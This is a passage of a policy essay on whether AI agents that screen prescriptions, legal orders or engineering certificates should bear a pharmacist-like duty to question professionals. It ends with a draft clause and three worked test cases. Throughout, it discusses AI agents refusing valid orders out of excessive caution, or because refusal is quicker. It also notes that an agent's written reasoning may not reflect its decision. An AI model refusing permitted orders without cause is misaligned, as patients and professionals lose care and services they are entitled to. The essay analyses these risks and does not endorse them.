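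An agent that discriminated through a proxy for a protected characteristic could break the law even if nobody intended to discriminate. Pharmacists' red flags for long journeys and cash payment carry a similar risk, because rural patients travel further and uninsured patients pay cash. A pharmacist who knows the area can discount a 50-mile journey. An agent could do the same only if it had the local information and gave it enough weight.

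### When several agents make the same mistake

When one pharmacist wrongly refuses a prescription, another may fill it. Suppose three pharmacies each wrongly refuse 10% of valid prescriptions, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three refuse a patient with a valid prescription is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three rely on one AI model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 10%.

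A shared model does better against dishonest customers, who need only one pharmacy to fill an invalid prescription. If three pharmacies each independently stop 90% of invalid prescriptions, someone who tries all three has a 27% chance of success (1 − 0.9³). If they share a model that stops 90%, the chance stays at 10% because all three make the same decision.

| How three pharmacies decide | Valid prescriptions that all three refuse | Invalid prescriptions that at least one fills |
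|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| With one shared model | 10% | 10% |

This advantage disappears when the checks come one after another. If a clinic's agent and a pharmacy's agent each miss 10% of invalid prescriptions independently, only 1% get past both, but if they use the same model and information, both miss the same 10%. A paper on business deals, summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010), describes gatekeepers such as lawyers and accountants as an "interacting web of protection". A second copy of the same model would add little to that protection.

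Real cases would fall between these extremes. Pharmacists' mistakes aren't independent, because one refusal can make the next pharmacist suspicious, and a head-office block like the one on Aaron Newcomb's prescriptions applies throughout a chain. AI models don't always give the same answer twice, and two agents built on one model may have different records to consult. A developer can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once if somebody reports it, but a corrupt doctor who finds wording that gets past the model can use it everywhere.

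### Agents compared with pharmacists

A pharmacist has years of training and a licence that the state can take away. An AI agent has no licence, but it may know more law and medicine than many licence holders. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can reason about laws written in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate the rules into code first. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades.

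O'Keefe and colleagues also describe research in which models judged reasonable behaviour much as jurors do. When deciding whether someone was negligent, both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost. That could help an agent apply a standard based on the usual course of professional practice. But neither exam grades nor agreement with jurors shows how well an agent can tell valid orders from invalid ones.

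Pharmacists also have a personal stake in the decision because they can lose their licences or go to prison, whereas any penalty for an agent's decision has to fall on its developer or user. Huang reads Kraakman as favouring gatekeepers who already have some reason to prevent misconduct, such as an auditor with a reputation to protect. An agent has no career to protect, but that also means it won't fill a prescription to please a store manager or refuse one for fear of the DEA. Its developer may well fear lawsuits, though, and could train excessive caution into every copy.

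Penalising companies can also discourage them from checking. Zittrain describes two early internet cases about defamatory messages. In 1991 a federal court found CompuServe not liable because it was a passive distributor with no reason to know about the material. In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened what its users posted. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the next year. If lawmakers penalised developers only when their agents had examined an order, developers would have a reason to sell agents that don't examine orders.

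The agent and the pharmacist would see different evidence. An agent in a doctor's office may see the chart, the appointment times and the bills, so one working for Shelton might have noticed the very short appointments that pharmacists couldn't see. But unlike a pharmacist, it wouldn't see the patient.

An agent can hold an order for a day without delaying others, whereas CVS's pharmacists allegedly worked against a fifteen-minute deadline. It can also ask questions easily, but it may have nobody suitable to ask. A pharmacist who doubts a doctor can call a hospice or another pharmacy, but a lawyer's agent that called a client's bank could reveal confidential information. The agent might therefore be able to ask only the lawyer whose order it doubts. It could consult a different lawyer about hard legal questions, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, but doing so every time would make it much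 less efficient.

An agent may also be easier to deceive, because most of what it knows about an order comes from files and messages that the professional controls or that someone else may have tampered with. Forgers deceive pharmacists too, but pharmacists can check a prescription against a state monitoring database that no single doctor controls. Law and engineering have no comparable database, so an agent there would often have to check a professional's word against that professional's own files.

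### Whose agent it is

The biggest difference between a pharmacist and an AI agent is that the pharmacist doesn't normally work for the doctor who wrote the prescription. In a letter, the executive director of the Texas Medical Board reminded doctors and pharmacists that each must use independent judgement and should talk to the other when concerns arise (Carlton, 2025).

Pharmacists are less independent of their employers. The American Pharmacists Association describes a Minnesota couple who tried to get ivermectin for Covid-19 in 2021. One pharmacist refused because the drug was not an appropriate treatment, and another cited company policy. Ivermectin isn't a controlled substance, so corresponding responsibility didn't apply, but company policy can influence decisions about opioids in the same way.

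An AI agent often works for the professional whose orders it would have to judge. The professional chooses it, pays for it, gives it instructions and can replace it. Auditors have a milder version of this problem, because the companies they check pay them. An auditor's close relationship with a company lets the auditor notice wrongdoing but also gives the auditor a reason to overlook it. Huang recounts the argument that this conflict of interest helps explain why gatekeepers failed to prevent the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

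Supporters of law-following AI can reply that an agent can refuse without being independent. The developer trains the model, so the user's payments need not affect what it refuses. Human employees also have to refuse to commit crimes for their boss. This is a good reply, but it relies on an employee's ordinary duty, which is much narrower than the pharmacist's. A nurse who knows that a prescription is fake shouldn't phone it in to a pharmacy, but the 1971 rule doesn't make her responsible for resolving red flags.

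Participants in the workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional tests for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that lawyers, for example, owe their clients. One suggestion was to extend these duties to a wider group, possibly including the general public. An agent with a duty to the public would be more like a pharmacist, but a lawyer might hesitate to trust it with a client's secrets.

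The comparison works much better for agents that receive orders from outside. A pharmacy might use an agent to review incoming prescriptions, and a bank might use one to review lawyers' payment instructions. These agents work for organisations the professional doesn't control, can compare orders from many professionals, and control something the professional needs. An agent that sends orders on behalf of a doctor or lawyer has few of these features, even if it uses the same model. So the fifth premise is roughly true of agents that receive orders and mostly false of agents that send them.

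A sending agent might still be useful as what Kraakman called a chaperone. Zittrain explains that chaperones monitor and influence clients over a long relationship, whereas bouncers turn bad customers away. While a doctor is still writing a prescription, for instance, an agent could point out that the chart records no examination. An honest doctor might then realise that the patient needs one, but a dishonest doctor would learn what to add to the chart.

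### The case for deference

One argument against the comparison is that an agent should simply carry out a professional's orders. If the doctor alone answers for a prescription, everyone knows whom to discipline or sue. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of AI tools for doctors, physicians wanted the tools to make clear that users remained legally and ethically responsible. One compared a drug-recommendation tool's "opinion" to another doctor's, which a physician must still weigh by professional standards. Adding a second responsible party could make both less careful, since each can assume the other has checked. Huang describes this problem among gatekeepers who share liability when a company sells shares to the public.

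The professional usually has more information than the agent. A doctor has examined the patient and may remember things that never reached the file. A lawyer may have a tactical reason for an odd filing that would take an hour to explain. An agent that has learned what is usual will tend to flag unusual orders, but a patient may need unusual treatment because the usual treatment has failed.

Another question is who should have power over a profession. O'Reilly reports that doctors who testified at the AMA's 2025 meeting agreed that pharmacists shouldn't be able to withhold prescribed medicine on their own authority. A year later, an AMA committee said that physicians should control what counts as a legitimate medical purpose. Delegates at the same meeting backed federal legislation to stop lay entities, such as insurers and private equity firms, from controlling doctors' clinical decisions.

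An AI developer could have this kind of control over every doctor who used its model. Pharmacists at least have their own licences and answer to state boards. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* warns that, under a badly designed system, companies that enforce the law against others could gain an "expansive area of unaccountable authority". Newcomb needed six months to get one pharmacy chain to reverse its decision, and a doctor might find a model's refusals no easier to challenge.

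These are strong reasons for an agent not to second-guess a doctor's choice of treatment, but they are weaker when the agent doubts that the doctor is treating anyone at all. The AMA's own board says that prescribing without a legitimate medical purpose is not the practice of medicine, so respect for medical judgement doesn't require anyone to comply with such a prescription.

The AMA wants federal investigators to use state definitions of medical practice, which mostly list activities such as diagnosing, treating and prescribing. Alabama's definition includes prescribing for any condition, "real or imaginary". That definition helps establish who needs a medical licence, but it wouldn't help an agent decide whether a licensed doctor's prescription was genuine.

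Deference is riskier for an agent that approves prescriptions for a pharmacy than for one that sends them from a doctor's office, because the pharmacy's agent may be the last check before the patient gets the drug.

The case for deference also depends on the professional having made the decision. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI agents that prescribe autonomously, one clinician wrote that they would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes. That objection concerns agents that choose the treatment, and the same clinician might accept responsibility for their own orders. But it can be hard to tell a clinician's decisions from an agent's. If an agent drafts hundreds of prescriptions and a doctor signs them unread, a screening agent that defers to the signature is deferring to the agent that wrote the drafts.

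## Drafting a duty for AI agents that receive professional orders

Lawmakers who wanted to adapt the pharmacist's duty for AI agents would have to write most of the rule from scratch. No US health-care law passed or proposed in 2025 or 2026 appears to make an AI system, or the company using it, responsible for screening a licensed professional's orders. It is hard to be certain because there are so many bills. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 in the first half of 2026, 29 of which became law. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May, according to Holland & Knight (2026). These surveys don't cover the legal and engineering professions, where such a bill could also exist.

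### Laws about AI that prescribes

The closest health-care bills treat AI as a prescriber rather than as a check on prescribers. The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would count an AI system as a prescribing practitioner if the state allowed it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the technology, according to congress.wiki (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2993* would bar doctors from letting AI prescribe unless the doctors kept full control of the prescription and responsibility for it. A California law, AB 489, prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed person, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *recent legislation*.

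Most state laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription (Quarles, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*). Utah has gone furthest in practice. It waived its rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The state's medical board wants the pilot stopped (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). By October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

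Before renewing a prescription, Doctronic's system checks for red flags such as drug interactions and refers any problem to a human clinician (Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). This resembles a pharmacist's duty to resolve doubts, but these red flags suggest that a drug may no longer suit the patient, not that a doctor is selling prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also excludes controlled substances, so corresponding responsibility doesn't apply to the renewals. A human pharmacist still dispenses the drug and, as a pharmacist pointed out in Drug Topics (2026), can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, which Doctronic can't do.

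Outside health care, some bills concern AI that breaks the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties. Liability would apply when a model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done the same. The bill might cover an agent that carried out an obviously criminal order. But it imposes no specific duty to question a professional, and it does nothing for people whose lawful orders an agent refuses.

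### Which orders and which agents

A duty could cover every professional order or only certain dangerous actions. The 1971 rule for pharmacists covers only controlled substances. A narrow scope suits AI agents too, because when bad orders are rare, most of a screen's warnings are false. A regulator could keep a list of covered actions, such as releasing a Schedule II drug, paying money out of a client's account or filing a safety certificate.

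Utah already does something similar with the roughly 190 medicines that Doctronic can renew. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. A regulator can correct such a list much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

The drafter also has to choose which agents to cover. An agent that reviews orders for a pharmacy or bank is more independent than one that works for the professional who issues them. A sensible rule would give both agents an employee's duty not to carry out an order they know is unlawful, but require only the independent agent to investigate suspicions.

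Either way, the agent needs a way to decide what is unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. Federal judges already do this when a case depends on state law and the state's courts haven't settled the point. The agent would have to ignore the chance of someone bribing the judge or hiding the evidence, since neither makes an act legal. The method works less well for rules that rarely reach a court, which probably include many professional standards. For those, the agent would need guidance from the profession or a human who knows the field.

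### What a licence or attestation settles

A current licence can show whether a professional is authorized to give a particular kind of order. The agent should check the licence against an up-to-date official register, since the CVS stores in Sanford filled prescriptions from doctors who had lost their registrations months earlier. But a licence doesn't show that a prescription has a legitimate purpose or that an engineer inspected a bridge.

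A drafter could treat an attestation as conclusive, ignore it, or count it as evidence. Treating it as conclusive would protect an agent that accepted a corrupt doctor's word, the protection Hayes sought but didn't get. Ignoring it would discard useful information, because most professionals tell the truth and can be punished for false statements.

Specific attestations are more useful than general ones. An engineer can tick a box marked "this order is lawful" without thinking, but a statement such as "I inspected this bridge on 3 May" is a factual claim that someone can check, and it is harder to explain away if false. The rule should also require the professional to make the statement personally, because an agent that drafts certificates could fill in the attestations too.

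O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that lack an ID attesting to their performance on tests of law-following. A pharmacy's agent could require the same kind of ID from a clinic's agent. The ID would be evidence that the clinic's agent wasn't designed to help with crimes, but it wouldn't show that the doctor had examined the patient.

### How much the agent must know

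Pharmacy law has struggled to choose between actual knowledge and reason to know as the standard for liability. A rule for agents could use both. An agent would have to refuse an order it knew was unlawful and inquire about one it had good reason to suspect. Failing to inquire would be a separate, less serious breach, which the government could establish without proving that the order was invalid.

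The duty is easier to justify for software than for a pharmacist, because an agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift and the penalty would be a fine on a company rather than prison or the loss of someone's career. But the test of suspicion should be what a competent person in the field would notice, because a model that searches millions of records can find something odd about almost anyone.

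The workshop on law-following AI discussed two other ways to judge an agent's conduct, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. The first would call an AI's conduct unreasonable if the AI caused injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same activity. This would require figures on how often pharmacists and other professionals make mistakes, which enforcement records don't provide. The second would judge both the AI and its developer, and hold the developer to a lower standard the more reasonably the AI had behaved. A developer could then benefit from building an agent that makes sensible inquiries, even if a forger sometimes deceives it.

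### How an AI agent could "know" something

A statute that uses "knowingly" should define it for software. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an agent knows whatever it was given for the task, much as a corporation has notice of what is in its own records. They suggest that information repeated often in a model's training data might count too. That seems too broad for professional orders, because a model might have been trained on a news story about a corrupt doctor without connecting it to the prescription it is screening.

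The agent's written reasoning is more specific evidence. If it wrote that a doctor's charts looked copied and then approved the prescription, a court could reasonably infer that it knew something was wrong. The absence of such a remark proves less, because written reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its decision. Relying heavily on this evidence would also give developers a reason to train agents not to write down their suspicions. Researchers may eventually be able to tell from a model's internals whether it foresaw a consequence, and O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts consider such findings along with instructions, past behaviour and other evidence.

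The drafter can probably avoid the philosophical question of whether any of this is really knowledge. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the workshop were evenly divided over whether human mental states are real inner experiences or whatever best explains a person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the explanatory view. The European Commission's guidelines on manipulative AI already cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it.

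O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, if lawmakers dropped the mental element for AI, the agent's version of a "deceptive business practice" should be written with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime. An agent might commit the offence if a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. This test avoids arguments about machine minds, but it is close to the "reason to know" test that Willett rejected for pharmacists. Lawmakers should therefore adopt it openly rather than by redefining "knowingly".

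### Whose knowledge counts

If the duty depends only on information available to the running model, a company can avoid it by keeping that information from its agent. A pharmacist who learns that a doctor sells prescriptions still knows it the next day, but a new copy of an agent may have no record of the earlier conversation. Under the approach in the Walmart ruling, what the compliance staff knew would count as the company's knowledge even if the agent had not been given that information.

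As with Walmart's compliance team, this could discourage the company from looking for problems, so the rule should require it to make some effort to find them. The rule could require a company that deploys a screening agent to run a hotline like the one in the DEA's agreement with Walmart, which is open to patients as well as employees, and to give the agent any substantiated reports.

The developer usually knows nothing about an individual order, but it may know from testing that its model misses altered dates or accepts false charts. Making the developer liable for hiding or ignoring a known defect would be fairer than treating it as if it knew about each prescription the model let through because of that defect.

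### Listing the warning signs

A statute that listed the warning signs would give clearer notice than the DEA's red flags gave pharmacists, but the list would soon be out of date, and dishonest professionals could tailor their orders to avoid the listed signs.

Federal drug law already combines fixed limits with a general standard. The statute, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes it, forbids refills of Schedule II prescriptions. It allows up to five refills of a Schedule III or IV prescription within six months, unless the doctor renews it. A computer can apply these limits by counting, but deciding whether a prescription has a legitimate medical purpose requires judgement.

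The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy memo shows how detailed a list can be when the risks are medical. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce blood clotting, Doctronic would have to ask about bleeding, symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and recent or planned invasive procedures. A "yes" to any of these would mean sending the request to a doctor. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the system would need a recent blood test on file and a doctor's visit at about three months.

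A list like this works because signs of bleeding, unlike the behaviour of corrupt doctors, don't change to avoid detection. A sensible compromise would be for a professional board to publish examples of warning signs and update them regularly, while making clear that one sign doesn't require refusal and that an order with none of the listed signs may still be invalid.

### Resolving doubts and keeping records

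The rule could name the exact evidence an agent must obtain or require only reasonable inquiries. The Utah memo describes a similar choice. Doctronic has a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed to a patient, but it may not have the patient's medical chart, which might reveal kidney disease or a doctor's suspicion that the patient is selling the drug. Utah's AI office considered allowing renewals only if Doctronic could get the chart or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.

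The office recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic must offer both and record why a patient declines. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the office feared that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. It also argued that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full chart. But it admitted that up-to-date records matter most for long-term illnesses, which Doctronic's renewals treat.

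The same problem would arise for an agent screening opioid prescriptions. If the rule required a full medical record, patients whose clinics couldn't share one would go without their medicine. A rule requiring reasonable inquiries would let the agent call a hospice instead. It should still say that a general confirmation from the person under suspicion isn't enough when better evidence is available.

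Pharmacists also have a useful option between filling a prescription and refusing it. According to the memo, most states let them give a patient a limited emergency supply of a long-term medicine if they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, the pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. These rules exclude controlled substances, so they wouldn't help with a doubtful oxycodone prescription. But AI agents could have similar options. A bank's agent could hold one suspicious payment and release the rest, or a public registry's agent could accept a filing provisionally.

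Record-keeping should be easier for an agent than for a pharmacist, provided that the rule specifies what to keep and for how long, which the DEA never did. The record should identify the warning sign, the person the agent contacted, the answer, the decision and the model version. It should include the original call log or message where possible, because a model's summary of a call may be wrong. A missing record could carry a small penalty without serving as proof that nobody made the inquiry. Records of lawyers' orders would need extra protection, since a complete record could reveal a client's secrets to investigators.

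### What an agent owes someone it refuses

A refusal affects the professional and often a patient or client. The professional needs to know the reason in order to correct a mistake. The patient needs to know at least that there is a problem and whether another pharmacy might help.

An agent that gives detailed reasons may teach a dishonest doctor what to change. That risk justifies withholding how the agent detected the problem, but not what it doubts. "We couldn't confirm that the hospice is treating this patient" gives an honest doctor enough information to fix the problem.

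People should also be able to appeal to a human. Legion, whose Utah pilot covers some psychiatric medicines, must refer patients to a human clinician whenever they ask for one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Similarly, a Virginia bill would stop health insurers from relying only on AI for adverse decisions, and another state's bill would require a qualified human to make the final decision to deny a claim and would specify what the denial notice must include (Healthesystems).

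The reviewer would need the power to overrule the agent and enough time to read the order. A refusal should not prevent the order from being taken elsewhere. If the agent tells others about its refusal, it should include the reason.

### A two-sided safe harbour

A safe harbour protects someone from a penalty if they follow certain steps. A two-sided safe harbour would protect the company whether its agent carried out or declined the order, as long as the agent made reasonable inquiries and decided in good faith on the answers. Protecting only refusals would make refusal the safest choice, while protecting only compliance would encourage the agent to approve anything after a token check.

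The invented pharmacy figures used earlier show why both decisions need protection. If *F* is now the company's loss from carrying out an invalid order and *R* is its loss from refusing a valid one, the company does better to refuse when the chance that an order is invalid exceeds *R*/(*F* + *R*).

| Flagged orders | Chance that an order is invalid | Cheaper choice if *F* = 5*R* | Cheaper choice if *F* = 100*R* |
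|---|---|---|---|
| Before any inquiry | 8% | Carry out | Refuse |
| Cleared by an inquiry | 1.9% | Carry out | Refuse |
| Still doubtful after an inquiry | 59% | Refuse | Refuse |

With the heavier penalty, refusing is always cheaper for the company. With the lighter one, the company makes the right choice after an inquiry but may not inquire, because an inquiry saves money only if it costs less than about 0.29*R*. So changing the size of the penalties can't easily solve both problems. A safe harbour helps because the company gets its protection only if the agent inquires.

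The main weakness is that a company with full protection has little reason to care which decision its agent makes after the inquiry. The agent might ask the right questions and then refuse because refusal is quicker. The protection should therefore apply only if the decision was reasonable given the answers. It also should not cover an order that the agent knew was unlawful.

Drafters would also have to decide whether the safe harbour should stop injured people from suing. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages for each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, six months' fees for one monthly medicine would be $24, so the patient could recover at most $200. Utah's AI office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. A safe harbour that blocked private lawsuits would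 recreate much the same problem by statute. Limiting it to government penalties would preserve patients' claims, but companies would still have some reason to be overcautious.

Courts have barely begun to consider such claims. Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said this was mostly because nobody had yet asked them to. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but insurers will have little experience to base prices on.

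### Penalties for unjustified refusal

A penalty for every mistaken refusal would push agents to approve doubtful orders. A better rule would penalise a company if its agent refused without making reasonable inquiries, kept refusing after the doubt had been resolved, or gave no reason and no access to a human reviewer. Minnesota's ban on refusing opioids solely because of a fixed dose limit follows a similar principle. The penalty could be modest for one refusal and rise if an audit found a pattern.

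Auditors would need to examine a random sample of both refused and approved orders. Utah's rules for Legion show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. In its first 250 cases, Legion's AI must agree with the reviewing doctor more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. But if only 1% of orders were invalid, an agent that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer about 99% of the time, so it would probably pass the test without catching any of the invalid ones. An agent screening professional orders should have separate limits for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

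Slides from the State of Utah describe Doctronic's AI as generally too cautious, "which is good". That is a fair view of an early trial in which doubtful cases go to a doctor, but it would be a poor principle for an agent whose refusal left a patient without medicine.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines these choices. "Deployer" means the organisation using the agent, and "listed action" means one on the regulator's list.

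1. An AI agent must not carry out a professional order that it knows is unlawful.
2. An agent acting for someone other than the professional must make reasonable inquiries before a listed action if a competent person in the field would suspect, from the information available to the agent, that the order is unlawful. A licence or attestation alone does not resolve a suspicion about the order's purpose or truth.
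3. If the suspicion remains, the agent must decline the order, promptly give the professional a reason, offer review by a qualified human and leave the professional free to send the order elsewhere.
4. An agent knows what is in the material it has processed for the order and any substantiated warning that the deployer holds about the professional.
5. The deployer is liable for breaches. It owes no penalty for carrying out or declining an order under paragraph 2 if the agent made reasonable inquiries, decided reasonably and in good faith on the answers, and recorded both. This protection does not cover a breach of paragraph 1.
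6. The deployer owes a penalty if such an agent declines a listed action without reasonable inquiries or without following paragraph 3.
7. No contract may waive these duties.

### Three test cases

Suppose a hospice doctor sends a pharmacy a prescription for a very high dose of morphine together with a benzodiazepine. The patient is dying at home and has taken opioids for years, so the prescription is valid. The pharmacy's agent reviews it before the pharmacist does.

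In another case, a lawyer tells her firm's agent to change the signing date on a contract from January 2026 to December 2025. She explains that the client wants to claim a tax deduction for 2025 that it isn't entitled to.

Finally, an engineer tells his firm's agent to file a certificate stating that he inspected a bridge on 3 May. He didn't inspect it, but nothing in the certificate or the agent's files reveals this. Another agent receives the certificate for the county.

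The table compares the clause with pure deference and with a strict rule that refuses any order showing a warning sign, without asking questions.

| Order | Pure deference | The clause | Strict refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice prescription | Approves it | Approves it if the hospice confirms the treatment | Refuses it |
| Backdated contract | Changes the date | Declines, because the lawyer has revealed the fraud | Refuses |
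| False bridge certificate | Files and accepts it | Files and accepts it | Files and accepts it |

The clause gives the right result for the hospice patient only if someone answers the phone and confirms the prescription. If it arrives on Friday night and nobody can confirm it until Monday, the agent must decline it, and the patient may spend the weekend in pain. Federal law allows a pharmacist to fill part of a Schedule II prescription, but the prescription still has to be valid. A pharmacist who knows the hospice might resolve the doubt, so the human review in paragraph 3 would have to be available at night. Pure deference would have served this patient better, but the agent would then also approve the same prescription from a doctor who was selling it.

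The backdating case is easy only because the lawyer is candid. She could say that the parties agreed in December but didn't do the paperwork until January. If that is true, the contract can keep its real signing date and state that it applies from December, and a helpful agent would suggest that wording. An agent following a strict rule that treated every earlier date as a warning sign would refuse even that wording.

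If she is lying, the emails that prove it may be in the firm's archive. But the agent works for her firm, so paragraph 2 doesn't require it to look for them, and paragraph 4 doesn't treat it as knowing what is in emails it hasn't processed. The clause leaves this gap to avoid making every lawyer's assistant an investigator. The tax authority's agent could make inquiries later if the contract looked suspicious, provided reviewing such claims was a listed action.

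The clause fails completely in the bridge case. The engineer's agent doesn't know about the lie, and the county's agent has no reason to suspect one. A strict refusal rule doesn't help either, because there is no warning sign. If the engineer had certified fourteen distant bridges on the same day, the county's agent would have to ask for evidence, but the engineer might send old photographs.

It would be better to change what counts as a valid certificate. The county could require dated photographs and sensor readings from the site, and store them where the engineer couldn't alter them. The law could also make a certificate void if no inspection took place, much as the 1971 rule treats invalid prescriptions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar approach for some agreements and government directives that lawless AI agents produce. Voiding the certificate wouldn't reveal the lie, but once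 someone discovered the lie, the county would have clear grounds to close the bridge until an engineer inspected it.
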